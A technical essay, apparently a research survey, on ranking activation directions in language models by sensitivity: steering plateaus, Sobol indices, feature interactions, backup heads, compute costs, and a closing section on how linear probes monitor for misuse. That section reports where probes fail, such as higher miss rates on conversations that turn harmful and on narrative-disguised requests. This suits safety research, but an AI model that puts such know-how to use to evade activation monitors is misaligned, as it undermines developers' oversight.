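With very large pushes, the output stops depending on the prompt. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why. Each layer normalises its input before using it, so the amount that later layers add stays bounded however large the push is. The pushed vector $\alpha v$ itself remains in the residual stream and eventually outweighs everything else. After the final normalisation, the logits approach

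$$W_U\,\text{LN}(v),$$

which contains the direction but not the prompt. Ranking directions by KL divergence at this stage measures how far the original prediction is from the tokens that each direction produces by itself. It no longer measures how the middle layers use the direction.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues added vectors for concepts such as joy and evil, at varying strengths, to the activations of eleven models with up to 8 billion parameters. The loss on a million tokens of web text rose quadratically for small perturbations and levelled off for large ones. Single-token probabilities often behaved differently. Many tokens related to the concept became more likely at first, then less likely as a few other tokens became dominant. So a direction can lose influence as the perturbation grows if influence is measured by one token's probability. In their simplified theoretical model, the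 strength at which each token's probability peaks also depends on the prompt.

### Error correction or general robustness

One explanation for plateaus comes from *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly activates others. To compute reliably, the network has to suppress these small errors while letting real features through. Heimersheim and Mendel call this suppression *error correction*. It would give each feature something like a threshold.

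Suppose the network suppresses any change of less than 1 in a feature. A push of length 5 spread evenly over 100 perpendicular features adds only 0.5 to each, so the network suppresses all of it. A push of the same length along one feature adds 5, so the network doesn't suppress it. Small pushes would then mostly measure how well the network suppresses noise, and larger ones would be needed to measure how it uses the feature.

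Alternatively, training may make a network robust around the activations that usually occur in it. Normalisation could contribute, because a vector halfway between two others is often shorter, and a push of fixed length changes the direction of a short vector more. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge that their plateau result may show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unusual activations.

Normalisation alone can't cause the plateaus. The untrained OLMo models that Janiak and colleagues tested had normalisation, but their curves were nearly straight. Shinkle and Heimersheim found almost the same plateaus in a version of GPT-2 Large without normalisation, although that model began as an ordinary GPT-2 and may have learned a substitute. When they held the feed-forward layers' outputs constant in the ordinary model, the plateaus disappeared. Doing the same to the attention layers had little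 effect. These results show that the feed-forward layers are responsible, but they are compatible with both explanations.

Comparing single directions with mixtures is a more direct test. If the response depends on a quadratic form $d^\top A d$, as it does for very small pushes, and there are more features than dimensions, the network can't be more sensitive to every feature than to every mixture. Even with just two perpendicular features, if their sensitivities are 4 and 1, an even mixture has a sensitivity of 2.5, which is higher than that of the second feature. Thresholds for individual features would instead make mixtures less effective, which corresponds to an exponent $p$ above 2.

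Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured average exponents between 2.24 and 2.63 for contrastive directions. The result held in six models, at several layers, and with KL divergence as the output measure. As they rotated the directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily to about 2. This favours some form of feature-specific processing over robustness that treats all directions alike. It also suggests that the ranking depends on perturbation size, since the effect of mixtures falls slightly relative to that of single directions once perturbations leave the quadratic range.

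However, the result doesn't establish that error correction causes the plateaus. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that real activations may lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface, and that the network may push slightly displaced activations back onto it. Finlayson and colleagues found signs of this when they inserted artificial activations into Llama. The activations at first changed length abnormally from layer to layer, then gradually came to behave like real ones. The network could do this without a separate threshold for each feature. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by adding small amounts of one inactive feature in a way that real text also does. The activation would stay on the surface, so only error correction would predict an initial plateau.

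### What to report with a ranking

A sensitivity ranking should come with the perturbation sizes in comparable units, such as the length of the change divided by the length of the original activation, which *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses. It should also include the rankings at several sizes and the rank correlations between them. A high correlation over the whole list can hide changes at the top, so the overlap between the top tens should be included too. If the top ten of 1,000 directions swapped places with the next ten, the rank correlation would still be above 0.9999, but someone using only the top ten would get a completely different set.

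One can also rank directions by the perturbation size they need to reach a fixed effect, but the ranking then depends on the effect chosen. In the two-direction example, A reaches 0.5 nats first, at a size of 2.2 compared with 3.7 for B, but B reaches 5 nats first, at 5.2 compared with 7.1 for A. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim abandoned a single threshold because the least responsive directions never reached it, while the most responsive crossed it at very small angles.

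Finally, the ranking should include the perturbation size at which the output becomes incoherent, preferably for each of the top directions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding this limit before choosing a steering strength, and suggest checking whether the output concentrates on a few tokens or no longer depends on the prompt. If the text in the two-direction example becomes incoherent at a size of 4, B's lead at 6 only means that B damages the output more.

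## How much do directions interact?

Suppose an activation contains two features, and the output is 1 if either is present and 0 if neither is. Removing one feature changes nothing because the other still produces the output, so removing features one at a time would give both a score of zero, even though removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. The gradient at the original activation is also zero along both features. If their strengths $a$ and $b$ vary smoothly and the output is $a + b - ab$, the slope along $a$ is $1 - b$, which is 0 when $b = 1$.

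Switching both features on and off at random avoids this problem. Three of the four equally likely combinations give an output of 1, so the output has a mean of 3/4 and a variance of 3/16. The output averages 1 when the first feature is on and 1/2 when it is off. The variance of those two averages is 1/16, a third of the total, so the first feature has a first-order index of 1/3. The second has the same index. The remaining third of the variance comes from their interaction, which counts towards both features' total indices, so each total index is 2/3.

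If the output required both features, all of these indices would be unchanged, but removing either feature would take the output from 1 to 0, so the two separate effects would sum to twice the joint effect. Sobol indices therefore measure how much features interact, but they don't distinguish features that can substitute for each other from features that are both required. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these cases OR and AND gates, and points out that methods based on removing components can't fully recover a model's OR gates.

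### Adding up the effects of SAE features

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how often such interactions occur between SAE features. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token, and randomly switched each one's contribution to the activation on or off. They kept the rest of the activation fixed, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, so switching all 16 on restored the original activation.

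They ran the model on 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets of features and recorded a score for each, such as the logit margin between the right and wrong forms of a verb. They then fitted an additive model, with a constant and one number per feature, to 256 of these subsets and tested it on the other 128. The *SAE additivity residual* is the share of the score's variance that the best additive model leaves unexplained.

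This residual equals one minus the sum of the first-order Sobol indices. To see why, let $u_i$ be 1 when feature $i$ is on and −1 when it is off. If each feature is on half the time, independently of the others, the Sobol decomposition of the score $g$ is

$$g = c_0 + \sum_i c_i u_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij} u_i u_j + \dots$$

Every product of the $u_i$ has a variance of 1, so each term's variance is its squared coefficient, and the first-order index $S_i$ is $c_i^2/\text{Var}(g)$. The best additive model keeps the constant and the single-feature terms and misses the rest:

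$$\text{SAR}_1 = 1 - \sum_i \frac{c_i^2}{\text{Var}(g)} = 1 - \sum_i S_i.$$

In the example with two interchangeable features, $g = \tfrac34 + \tfrac14u_1 + \tfrac14u_2 - \tfrac14u_1u_2$, which gives a residual of 1/3.

The experiment comes close to a Sobol analysis of activation directions in models that generate text. Ma and colleagues used their fits to compare subsets rather than rank individual features, but squaring the fitted numbers would give a first-order ranking for each prompt.

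Experiments on Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B covered six tasks, including copying a name, recalling a fact and comparing numbers. The median residual was between 0.015 and 0.082, so single-feature effects explained about 92% to 98% of the variance. Because the additive model has only 17 coefficients, fitting error should inflate these residuals by only about 7%.

With so little interaction, first-order and total indices must give similar rankings, because a feature's total index can exceed its first-order index by at most the residual. If the residual is 0.05, only features whose first-order indices are less than 0.05 apart can change places, so a feature with a first-order index of 0.2 will always have a higher total index than one with 0.1. The average first-order index of 16 features is about 0.06, so interactions could reorder much of the list, but a feature that leads by more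 than 0.05 would stay first.

Interactions matter more in earlier layers. The figures above come from layers about two thirds to three quarters of the way through each model. At the earliest layers tested in the same models, the residual was between 0.11 and 0.32. It fell from the earliest to the latest layer in eight of nine comparisons using SAE features, and in eight of nine using other axes. Part of the decline therefore seems to come from having fewer layers left to run.

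Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs of features improved the predictions further. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured scores on unseen subsets rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959, and it rose in all 18 combinations of model and task. Replacing the pair terms with 120 randomly chosen three-feature terms gave worse predictions in all 18, so the improvement didn't come just from having more coefficients.

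### SAE features against rotated axes

Changing the axes can turn interactions into single-variable effects, as it did for the product $3cd$ in the four-input model. Ma and colleagues therefore tested whether SAE features interact less than other axes in the same space. They mixed each prompt's 16 contributions into 16 new vectors with the same span and the same sum. With only three contributions, $p$, $q$ and $r$, one such mixture is

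$$\frac{2p+2q-r}{3},\quad \frac{2q+2r-p}{3},\quad \frac{2r+2p-q}{3}.$$

Removing the first of these vectors takes away two thirds of $p$ and $q$ and adds a third to $r$.

The SAE features had a lower median residual in all 18 comparisons, but the size of the gap varied:

| Model and task | Residual, SAE features | Residual, rotated axes | Prompts where SAE features interacted less than the median rotation |
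|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
| Gemma, recalling a fact | 0.0556 | 0.0943 | 92% |
| Gemma, choosing between two names | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

This is good evidence that SAE features are sensible axes for a sensitivity ranking, because scores measured one feature at a time better predict what combinations will do. The gap can't come from larger changes, since switching the rotated vectors on and off produces activations with the same mean and covariance as switching the features.

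One possible explanation is that later layers respond to each feature separately and nonlinearly, for example only above a threshold. The effects of individual features would then add up, but the effects of mixtures of features would not. Alternatively, the mixtures may create less realistic activations. Switching an SAE feature leaves it either absent or at its normal strength, while switching the rotated vectors leaves roughly a third of feature strengths negative or above normal.

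The test doesn't compare how influential the two sets of directions are, since both span the same 16 dimensions, determined by the SAE. It also leaves out the partly random SAEs that matched trained ones in some other tests, so it's unclear how much an SAE must be trained before its directions' effects add up this well.

An SAE's reconstruction error is a poor predictor of how additive its features are. Across six SAEs for one layer of Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error had correlations of −0.11 to −0.01 with how often the additive model predicted the wrong sign for the effect of a subset of features, and 0.27 to 0.43 with the additivity residual.

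### Combining steering directions

Additive predictions were much worse when Ma and colleagues added steering directions instead of removing features. They used 16 published SAE directions, each at a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Single-direction effects left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained. Adding pair terms to the additive model raised the rank correlation between predicted and measured accuracies from 0.5874 to 0.7790.

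Adding pair terms raised the rank correlation from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.42 in law, where there may have been too little data to fit the extra coefficients well. The additive model tended to do worse as the number of directions grew. In a smaller test, its residual was 0.26 with six directions and 0.79 with twenty.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap, although the researchers didn't vary them one at a time. The most obvious difference is that one measured accuracy, while the removal experiments measured logits. Accuracy changes only when a different option becomes the most likely, so unlike logits, it can show an interaction even if the directions' effects on the logits are perfectly additive. Suppose the right answer is 3 logits behind, and each of two directions raises it by 2. Neither direction changes the answer alone,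 but together they do.

The size of the changes probably matters too. Removing a feature keeps its strength within the usual range, while steering can push it beyond that range. Halving the removals lowered the additivity residual in eight of nine settings, as we would expect if the network is closer to linear for small changes.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide related evidence from four models judging whether statements were true. They gradually moved one or two key neurons from their value on a true statement to that on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how much later directions contributed to the verdict at each step. For 68 of 81 directions, the contribution changed linearly. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at settings in between with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. When they pushed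 the neurons past their value on the matching statement, the response levelled off. Effects add up while the response is linear, but once it levels off, several pushes in the same direction do less than the sum of their separate effects.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports second derivatives close to zero for most features. But features can still interact when the output is linear in each one separately. For example, $3cd$ is linear in $c$ for any fixed $d$, but its slope depends on $d$.

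Finally, the steering directions were added at layers 12 to 30, so some of them passed through many more layers than the removals did. Adding a direction at one layer can also change how the network responds to one added at the next layer.

Combined steering can give disappointing results even when the directions don't interact. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that applying two vectors at once reduced the intended traits by at least 15%, and that one trait often dominated. This could happen in a linear network if the vectors partly cancel. *ORBIT* (2026) measured a cosine of −0.45 between its vectors for "concise" and "expert". If both have length 1, their sum contains only 0.55 of the concise direction. The expert vector would reduce conciseness by the same amount on its own, so the loss is a first-order effect.

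Using more features can also weaken steering. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, tried to make Gemma-2-9B answer from a supplied text when the text contradicted what the model had learned in training. On 200 examples, some single features worked better than steering with all the features chosen by correlation. They then chose eight features that many of the other candidates helped to activate, and these worked better together than any did alone. Their method also tunes the steering strength for a small number of features, so the comparison with the larger set doesn't isolate the effect of interactions.

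### Backup components

The clearest large interactions come from removing whole components, such as attention heads. In one standard test, GPT-2 small reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of removing the three heads that contribute most to producing the correct name. The logit margin between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

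To find the backups, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each head, first from the intact model and then from the model without its three main heads. They ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. In the example with two interchangeable features, removing the second has an effect of 0 while the first is present and 1 once the first is removed, so the second would score 1. This growth equals the sum of all the interactions between a head and the three removed heads, including those that involve three or more heads.

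The method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method's rate fell to 40%. The method therefore detects backups for particular heads, not a general response to damage.

However, backup behaviour can occur even when every component responds linearly. Suppose an early component adds 3 to the margin, and a later one adds 3 minus 0.9 times the early component's contribution. The later one normally adds 0.3, for a total of 3.3. If we remove the early component, the later one adds 3, so the margin falls by only 0.3. Removing only the later one also lowers the margin by 0.3. Removing both lowers it by 3.3, which is 5.5 times the sum of the separate effects.

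Ahmad and colleagues argue that real backups work in much this way. In the same GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach responded linearly, and all seven opposed the main signal. On this account, the backups always push against the signal rather than switching on when something breaks, and removing the signal removes the opposition. Results from components in different layers may therefore exaggerate how much directions within one layer interact. If all the later layers responded linearly, the effects of removing directions at a single layer would add exactly.

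Removing two components together can also do less damage than the sum of their separate effects. In AlphaMed-8B, a medical model, *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) found that removing a group of heads and a group of neurons together did about 24% less damage than that sum. We would expect this shortfall if the two groups depend on each other, as in an AND gate. The paper calls it redundancy, but removing interchangeable components together would do more damage than the sum. The result comes from a single unreplicated measurement, and the interactions in the other models were too small to interpret.

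These effects can distort both rankings and the tests of them. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the activation-patching score for one component includes its interactions with others, which can hide or inflate the component's importance. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compares gradient rankings with the effects of removing components from models that reverse or sort sequences. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting, partly because some early components had high gradient scores but seemed unimportant when removed one at a time. Removing those components together did 14 times the damage predicted from the individual removals, so the gradient scores may have been more accurate than the one-at-a-time test suggested.

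### Interactions among three or more components

A model that includes every pair term can still miss interactions among three features. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of three features are present, and 0 otherwise. If the features are switched on and off at random, every first-order index and every pair term is 0, but each feature's total index is 1. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove that common interaction scores handle this case badly, because some give every pair a score of zero and others spread the three-way effect over the pairs.

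One way to measure interaction is to record the smallest and largest improvement that a component makes across all combinations of the others. In a test of all 1,024 subsets of ten heads in GPT-2's name-completion circuit, one head changed the logit margin by only 0.02 on its own but improved it by 0.44 in its most favourable combination. The head can therefore matter, but taking the largest of 512 values, one for each combination of the other nine heads, exaggerates its usual role. The total Sobol index would average over these combinations.

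With hundreds of components, testing every subset is impossible. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) switches inputs off at random, fits a set of decision trees to the model's outputs, and extracts the coefficients $c_i$, $c_{ij}$ and so on from the trees. The sum of the squares of all coefficients that involve an input, divided by the variance, estimates that input's total Sobol index.

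The method was applied to attention heads in Llama-3.1 8B, with accuracy on history questions as the score. Keeping the heads selected by a model with interactions gave higher test accuracy than keeping those selected by an additive model. Interactions accounted for more of the variance in deeper layers, the opposite of the usual trend for SAE features. Switching off whole heads and scoring by accuracy may both contribute to this difference, so we can't assume that interactions always shrink in deeper layers.

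In tests on film reviews and image captions, Butler and colleagues also found that when a group of inputs had a large interaction coefficient, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one input did too. If the same pattern holds for activation directions, cases like the three-feature example will be rare, and a first-order screen will seldom discard a direction that matters only through its interactions. But those inputs were words and image patches, and no one has published an equivalent test for directions inside a model.

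## How much computation does a ranking take?

The cost of a ranking depends mainly on the number of *runs*. In each run, the experimenter changes the activation at one layer and computes the next-token distribution from there. For $p$ directions, Morris screening takes $r(p+1)$ runs with $r$ trajectories, and a full set of Sobol indices takes $N(p+2)$ runs with $N$ rows. The residual stream of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and a typical SAE dictionary might have 65,536 features:

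| | 4,096 directions | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|
| Morris, $r = 20$ | 81,940 | 1,310,740 |
| Sobol, $N = 1{,}000$ | 4,098,000 | 65,538,000 |

The Sobol figures are 50 times higher only because $N$ is 50 times $r$. The Jansen estimate of the total index doesn't use the outputs of table $B$, so computing only total indices takes $N(p+1)$ runs. With 20 rows, that is the same number of runs as Morris screening with 20 trajectories.

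### One prompt or many

These counts are for one ranking. With 4,096 directions, repeating the analysis on each of 500 prompts would take 41 million runs for Morris or 2 billion for Sobol, and would produce 500 rankings. To get one ranking that holds on average across prompts, we can treat the prompt as another random input and draw a new one for each row, which keeps the Sobol total at 4,098,000 runs. Guo and colleagues did this with whole layers, using 12,000 swaps (24 units for each of 500 pairs of prompts) and 500 runs without a swap.

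Drawing prompts at random changes what the index measures, because the output's variance then includes differences between prompts. If those differences make up 90% of the variance, every direction's total index is a tenth of what it would be without them. The ranking stays the same because all the indices have the same denominator.

Using few rows also means using few prompts. If a direction affects only 1% of prompts, 20 trajectories with one prompt each will miss it 82% of the time, while 1,000 rows will include about ten prompts it affects.

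### Gradients and GPU time

A *backward pass* works back through the network from one output number to compute its derivatives at an earlier layer. One pass gives the derivative along every direction. Barbedienne and colleagues note that estimating the derivatives by finite differences takes $p+1$ runs. After the backward pass, scoring all 65,536 features requires only one dot product per feature, or about 270 million multiplications in total. Processing one token with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 30 times as many.

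One backward pass per prompt is also enough to estimate the effect on the whole output distribution. The pullback Fisher matrix $G$ is an average over tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities, so we can draw a single token per prompt and use the gradient of its log-probability. The estimate from one prompt is very noisy, but the noise averages out over thousands of prompts.

Solving for the best steering direction takes more computation. In the approximation that Wang and colleagues use for 8-billion-parameter models, the main step multiplies $G$ by a vector 140 times. They estimate about 280 partial forward passes per case for this step, plus two for each of 30 steering steps, or about 340 in total. The 280 seems to include only the two forward passes in each multiplication, not the backward pass.

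Their experiments also allow a rough estimate of GPU time. The 450 Llama-3-8B cases took 10.8 GPU-hours, or 86 seconds per case. Dividing by the 340 partial passes per case gives about 0.25 seconds per pass, though the true figure should be lower because the 86 seconds also cover the backward passes and the rival steering methods. At 0.25 seconds per pass, Morris screening of 4,096 directions would take about 6 hours on one GPU, and the Sobol analysis about 12 days. For 65,536 features, they would take about 4 days and 6 months. Batching many changed activations could reduce all of these times considerably.

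### Estimating very small indices

There must be enough rows to measure small indices. If 4,096 independent directions contributed equally and didn't interact, each index would be 1/4,096, or about 0.00024.

The squared-difference estimate of the first-order index can't measure an index that small, because it subtracts a noisy average from 1. In this example the true average is 0.99976, and the sampling error of the estimated average is roughly $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ rows. With 1,000 rows the error is about 0.03, or 130 times the index. Reducing the error to the size of the index would take nearly 17 million rows, or about 69 billion runs.

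The Jansen estimate of the total index averages the squared differences between runs that differ in only one coordinate. If that coordinate has little influence, the differences are typically small (Owen, 2012, *Better estimation of small Sobol' sensitivity indices*), and so is the error in the estimate. If the differences are normally distributed, the relative error with $N$ rows is $\sqrt{2/N}$, whatever the size of the index. With 1,000 rows, that is 4.5%, even for an index of 0.00024.

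Guo and colleagues' results roughly fit this pattern. In one analysis of GPT-2 small, which reweighted the prompt pairs to correct an imbalance, the top three units had indices of 0.197, 0.045 and 0.030. Their 95% intervals imply standard errors of about 14%, 11% and 9% of those values. These are somewhat larger than the 6% the formula gives for 500 pairs, but the smaller indices had smaller standard errors.

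Small first-order indices can be measured with a different formula from the most popular one. *Monte Carlo estimators of first- and total-orders Sobol' indices* (Azzini, Mara and Rosati, 2020) describes the popular formula, which multiplies an output by the difference between the outputs of two runs that differ only in the chosen input. Because only the difference is small, the error can be larger than the index. The paper's variance formula implies an error of about 0.0007 for our example with 1,000 rows, still almost three times the index, even if the output has a mean of zero. Azzini and colleagues and Owen each propose multiplying two small differences instead. Both methods need about twice as many runs, 8,194,000 for 4,096 directions.

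Owen's version is worth the extra runs only when the index is small. After accounting for those runs, on a test function with six inputs, it was 5.5 times as efficient as the popular formula for an index of 0.010 but 0.74 times as efficient for an index of 0.165.

*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) supports using Jansen's formula for total indices. It compared eight estimators while randomly varying the test function, the input distributions and the number of runs. Jansen's was among the most accurate both for ranking inputs and for estimating the true values. However, the tests had at most 100 inputs, so the evidence that it is accurate with thousands of directions comes mostly from the theory.

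Even with a good estimator, which directions rank at the top of a long list depends partly on chance. If all 4,096 directions had the same total index, the highest estimate from 20 rows would typically be about 2.5 times the true value, so one direction would look clearly more influential than the others. With 1,000 rows, the highest estimate would be only about 16% too high. The leading directions should therefore be measured again on new prompts.

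### Ways to save runs

If we change only the last token's activation, we can reduce the computation without affecting the result. In the language models discussed here, a token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so we can store everything the model computed for the earlier tokens and send only the last token through the remaining layers. For a 100-token prompt and a push halfway up the model, this takes roughly 1/200 of the arithmetic of a full pass. Pushes at earlier tokens take more arithmetic because the model must also recompute all the tokens after them.

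We can reduce the number of runs by dividing 4,096 directions into 64 groups of 64 and swapping each group's coordinates together. A Sobol analysis of the groups takes 66,000 runs with 1,000 rows. Analysing the 512 directions in the eight highest-ranked groups takes another 514,000, so the total is about a seventh of the runs needed to analyse all 4,096 directions individually. A group's total index is at least as large as any member's, so a group with an index near zero contains no directions that are influential for the chosen ranges and output.

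If we discard groups with middling scores, we might lose the strongest direction. If the effects are additive, 64 directions with indices of 0.0003 each give their group an index of 0.019, but a group with one direction at 0.01 and 63 with no effect has an index of only 0.01.

*Sequential bifurcation* instead moves all the members of a group by one step together, then repeatedly splits the groups that have an effect. It can find a single influential direction among 4,096 in 12 halvings. But Barbedienne and colleagues point out that it assumes that the response is nearly linear and that the signs of the effects are known. If one direction raises a logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2, pushing both changes nothing, and the method discards them. Swapping in random values avoids this problem, because the two directions' variances add even when their effects have opposite signs.

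If only 50 of a dictionary's 65,536 features are active at a token, Morris screening of those features takes 1,020 runs and a Sobol analysis takes 52,000. Ranking only the active features is enough for studying what the model is doing on that prompt, but it leaves out inactive features that would have a large effect if we pushed along them, and steering may need those features. The active set also changes between prompts, so a general ranking still has to cover many more than 50 features.

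Fel et al. and Jourdan et al. keep the list short in another way, by scoring only the concepts they extract, so directions that the extraction leaves out get no score.

A **surrogate model** is an approximation fitted to a limited number of real runs. Once it's fitted, we can estimate sensitivity indices from it with almost no further computation. One common choice, Gaussian process regression, also provides uncertainty estimates. But Azzini and colleagues recommend surrogates only when the function is smooth and doesn't have too many inputs. A surrogate with one coefficient per pair of directions would have only 435 coefficients for 30 directions, but about 8.4 million for 4,096 directions, which is twice the number of runs in the full Sobol analysis.

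Vannucci fits surrogates to existing data instead of data from designed runs. The first-order indices computed from these surrogates approach the true ones as the amount of data grows, if the inputs are independent and the surrogate's error shrinks to zero. If a surrogate misses a direction's rare effect, it will give that direction a low score, however many times we sample the surrogate.

The binning method of Portone and colleagues is a given-data estimator, so it needs no extra runs for extra directions, but it needs enough samples to overcome the noise. In their test with 1,000 inputs, the true first-order indices summed to 0.35. The positive estimates summed to 4.37 with 1,000 samples, 0.68 with 10,000, and 0.36 with 100,000.

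For inputs with no first-order effect, the noise shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, faster than the usual $1/\sqrt N$. Portone and colleagues' cutoff for distinguishing an index from zero shrinks at the same rate. In a satellite-image network with 10,696 weights, 50,000 runs gave a cutoff of 0.00065, and 209 weights had indices above it. In an image classifier with about 174,000 weights, 750,000 runs gave a cutoff of 0.000048, and the indices of 1,205 weights were above it.

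Extrapolating from either experiment suggests that the cutoff would reach 1/4,096 at about 130,000 to 150,000 samples. In a language model, every token of ordinary text can serve as a sample, so this would take little compute, although more tokens would be needed because neighbouring tokens are not independent. The method does not estimate total indices, and it can't distinguish directions that cause a change from those that merely accompany it.

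### A staged procedure

The methods that need the least computation can shorten the list of directions for those that need more. Barbedienne and colleagues describe Morris screening as a common first step before an analysis that needs more computation. Gradients can be used to shorten the list before both. The cutoffs below are illustrative, and no published study appears to have tested this sequence on activation directions. The computation estimates assume that a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes.

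| Stage | Directions tested | Cost in forward passes | Directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients on 10,000 prompts | 4,096 | 30,000 | 300 |
| Morris, 50 starting points, three step sizes | 300 | 45,050 | 30 |
| Sobol, 2,000 rows | 30 | 64,000 | Final ranking |

The total is about 139,000 passes, a thirtieth of the number needed for a Sobol analysis of all 4,096 directions. At 0.25 seconds per pass, these 139,000 passes would take about 10 hours.

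The main danger is a false negative, since no later stage can recover a direction that an earlier one discarded. The gradient stage would tend to discard directions whose effects begin only beyond an activation plateau, and features that can substitute for each other. In Guo and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small, the unit that ranked first by swaps ranked 13th of 24 by gradients, so keeping only the top half of the gradient ranking would have eliminated it. Scoring directions by their mean squared gradient at least prevents effects of opposite sign from cancelling. Computing some gradients at points between two real activations could also reveal directions that matter beyond the plateau.

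Morris screening at several step sizes can catch directions that affect the output only under larger pushes, provided the first stage keeps them. But with one prompt per starting point, 50 starting points have about a 60% chance of missing an effect that occurs on only 1% of prompts. Barbedienne and colleagues describe an adaptive version by Sohier and others that takes extra samples for inputs with low estimated influence, because those might be wrongly discarded.

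Another safeguard is to add some randomly chosen rejects to the next stage. If none of 100 random rejects from the gradient stage is influential, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the rejects are. But 3% of the 3,796 rejects is about 114 directions, so this check can detect a bad screening rule but can't rule out that a few influential directions were rejected.

The Sobol stage can also score a direction too low because an earlier stage removed a related one. In the earlier example of two interchangeable features, if only one is among the 30 remaining directions, the analysis holds the other at its original value. If the discarded feature is present, varying the remaining one never changes the output, so its total index is 0 instead of 2/3.

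## What would a ranking tell a safety monitor?

A sensitivity ranking measures what happens when someone changes a model's activations. A safety monitor leaves the activations as they are and looks in them for signs of trouble, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Many monitors use a *probe*, a small classifier that developers train on activations from labelled examples. A linear probe multiplies an activation $x$ by a weight vector $w$ and raises an alarm when

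$$w \cdot x > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. The vector $w$ points along an activation direction, but training selects it for how well it separates harmful from harmless text, whatever effect a push along it would have.

Suppose activations along $w$ are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 on harmless text and 4 on harmful text. A threshold of 2 then catches 97.7% of the harmful texts and flags 2.3% of the harmless ones. Those rates would be the same even if the direction had no effect on later layers. Conversely, a direction can greatly change the output when pushed along but be useless to a monitor, because activations along it have the same distribution on harmful and harmless text.

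### Probes in use

Probes need little computation because the model has already produced the activations. In 2025, Anthropic reported that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that was 2% of the size of the monitored model. Developers therefore tend to use probes as a first check. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

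*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Anthropic. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. A false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. The system also needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that checked every exchange.

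At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared probes with a language model prompted to detect requests for cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. These are the error rates for the probe they selected and for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
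| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, conversations that turn harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks, requests disguised as narratives | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The probe used less than a ten-thousandth as much compute as the language model. Using the language model only for the 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain gave a lower error rate than using either alone, though the error bars were wide.

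The company Reflection AI built a probe for its own model, Beam. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) reports that the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in agents' conversations, while the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7% by reading the text. The researchers set both to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, but the probe flagged more harmless passages, 10.8% compared with 7.2%. When the task was only to flag conversations that contained harm somewhere, the two were nearly equal, at 94.1% and 92.6%. The probe's main advantage was therefore in locating the harm. The probe had also been trained on about a million labelled passages, whereas Kimi K3 worked from a prompt.

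None of these developers chose a probe's weights by measuring influence, and some of the probes don't correspond to a single direction. The probe for Beam computes 64 nonlinear features of each activation and combines them with a memory of earlier tokens, so it can use information that no single direction contains.

A monitor can use SAE features as inputs even if those features have little influence on the model's output distribution. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes on SAE features outperformed probes on raw activations when run-time computation was limited.

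### Directions that detect without steering

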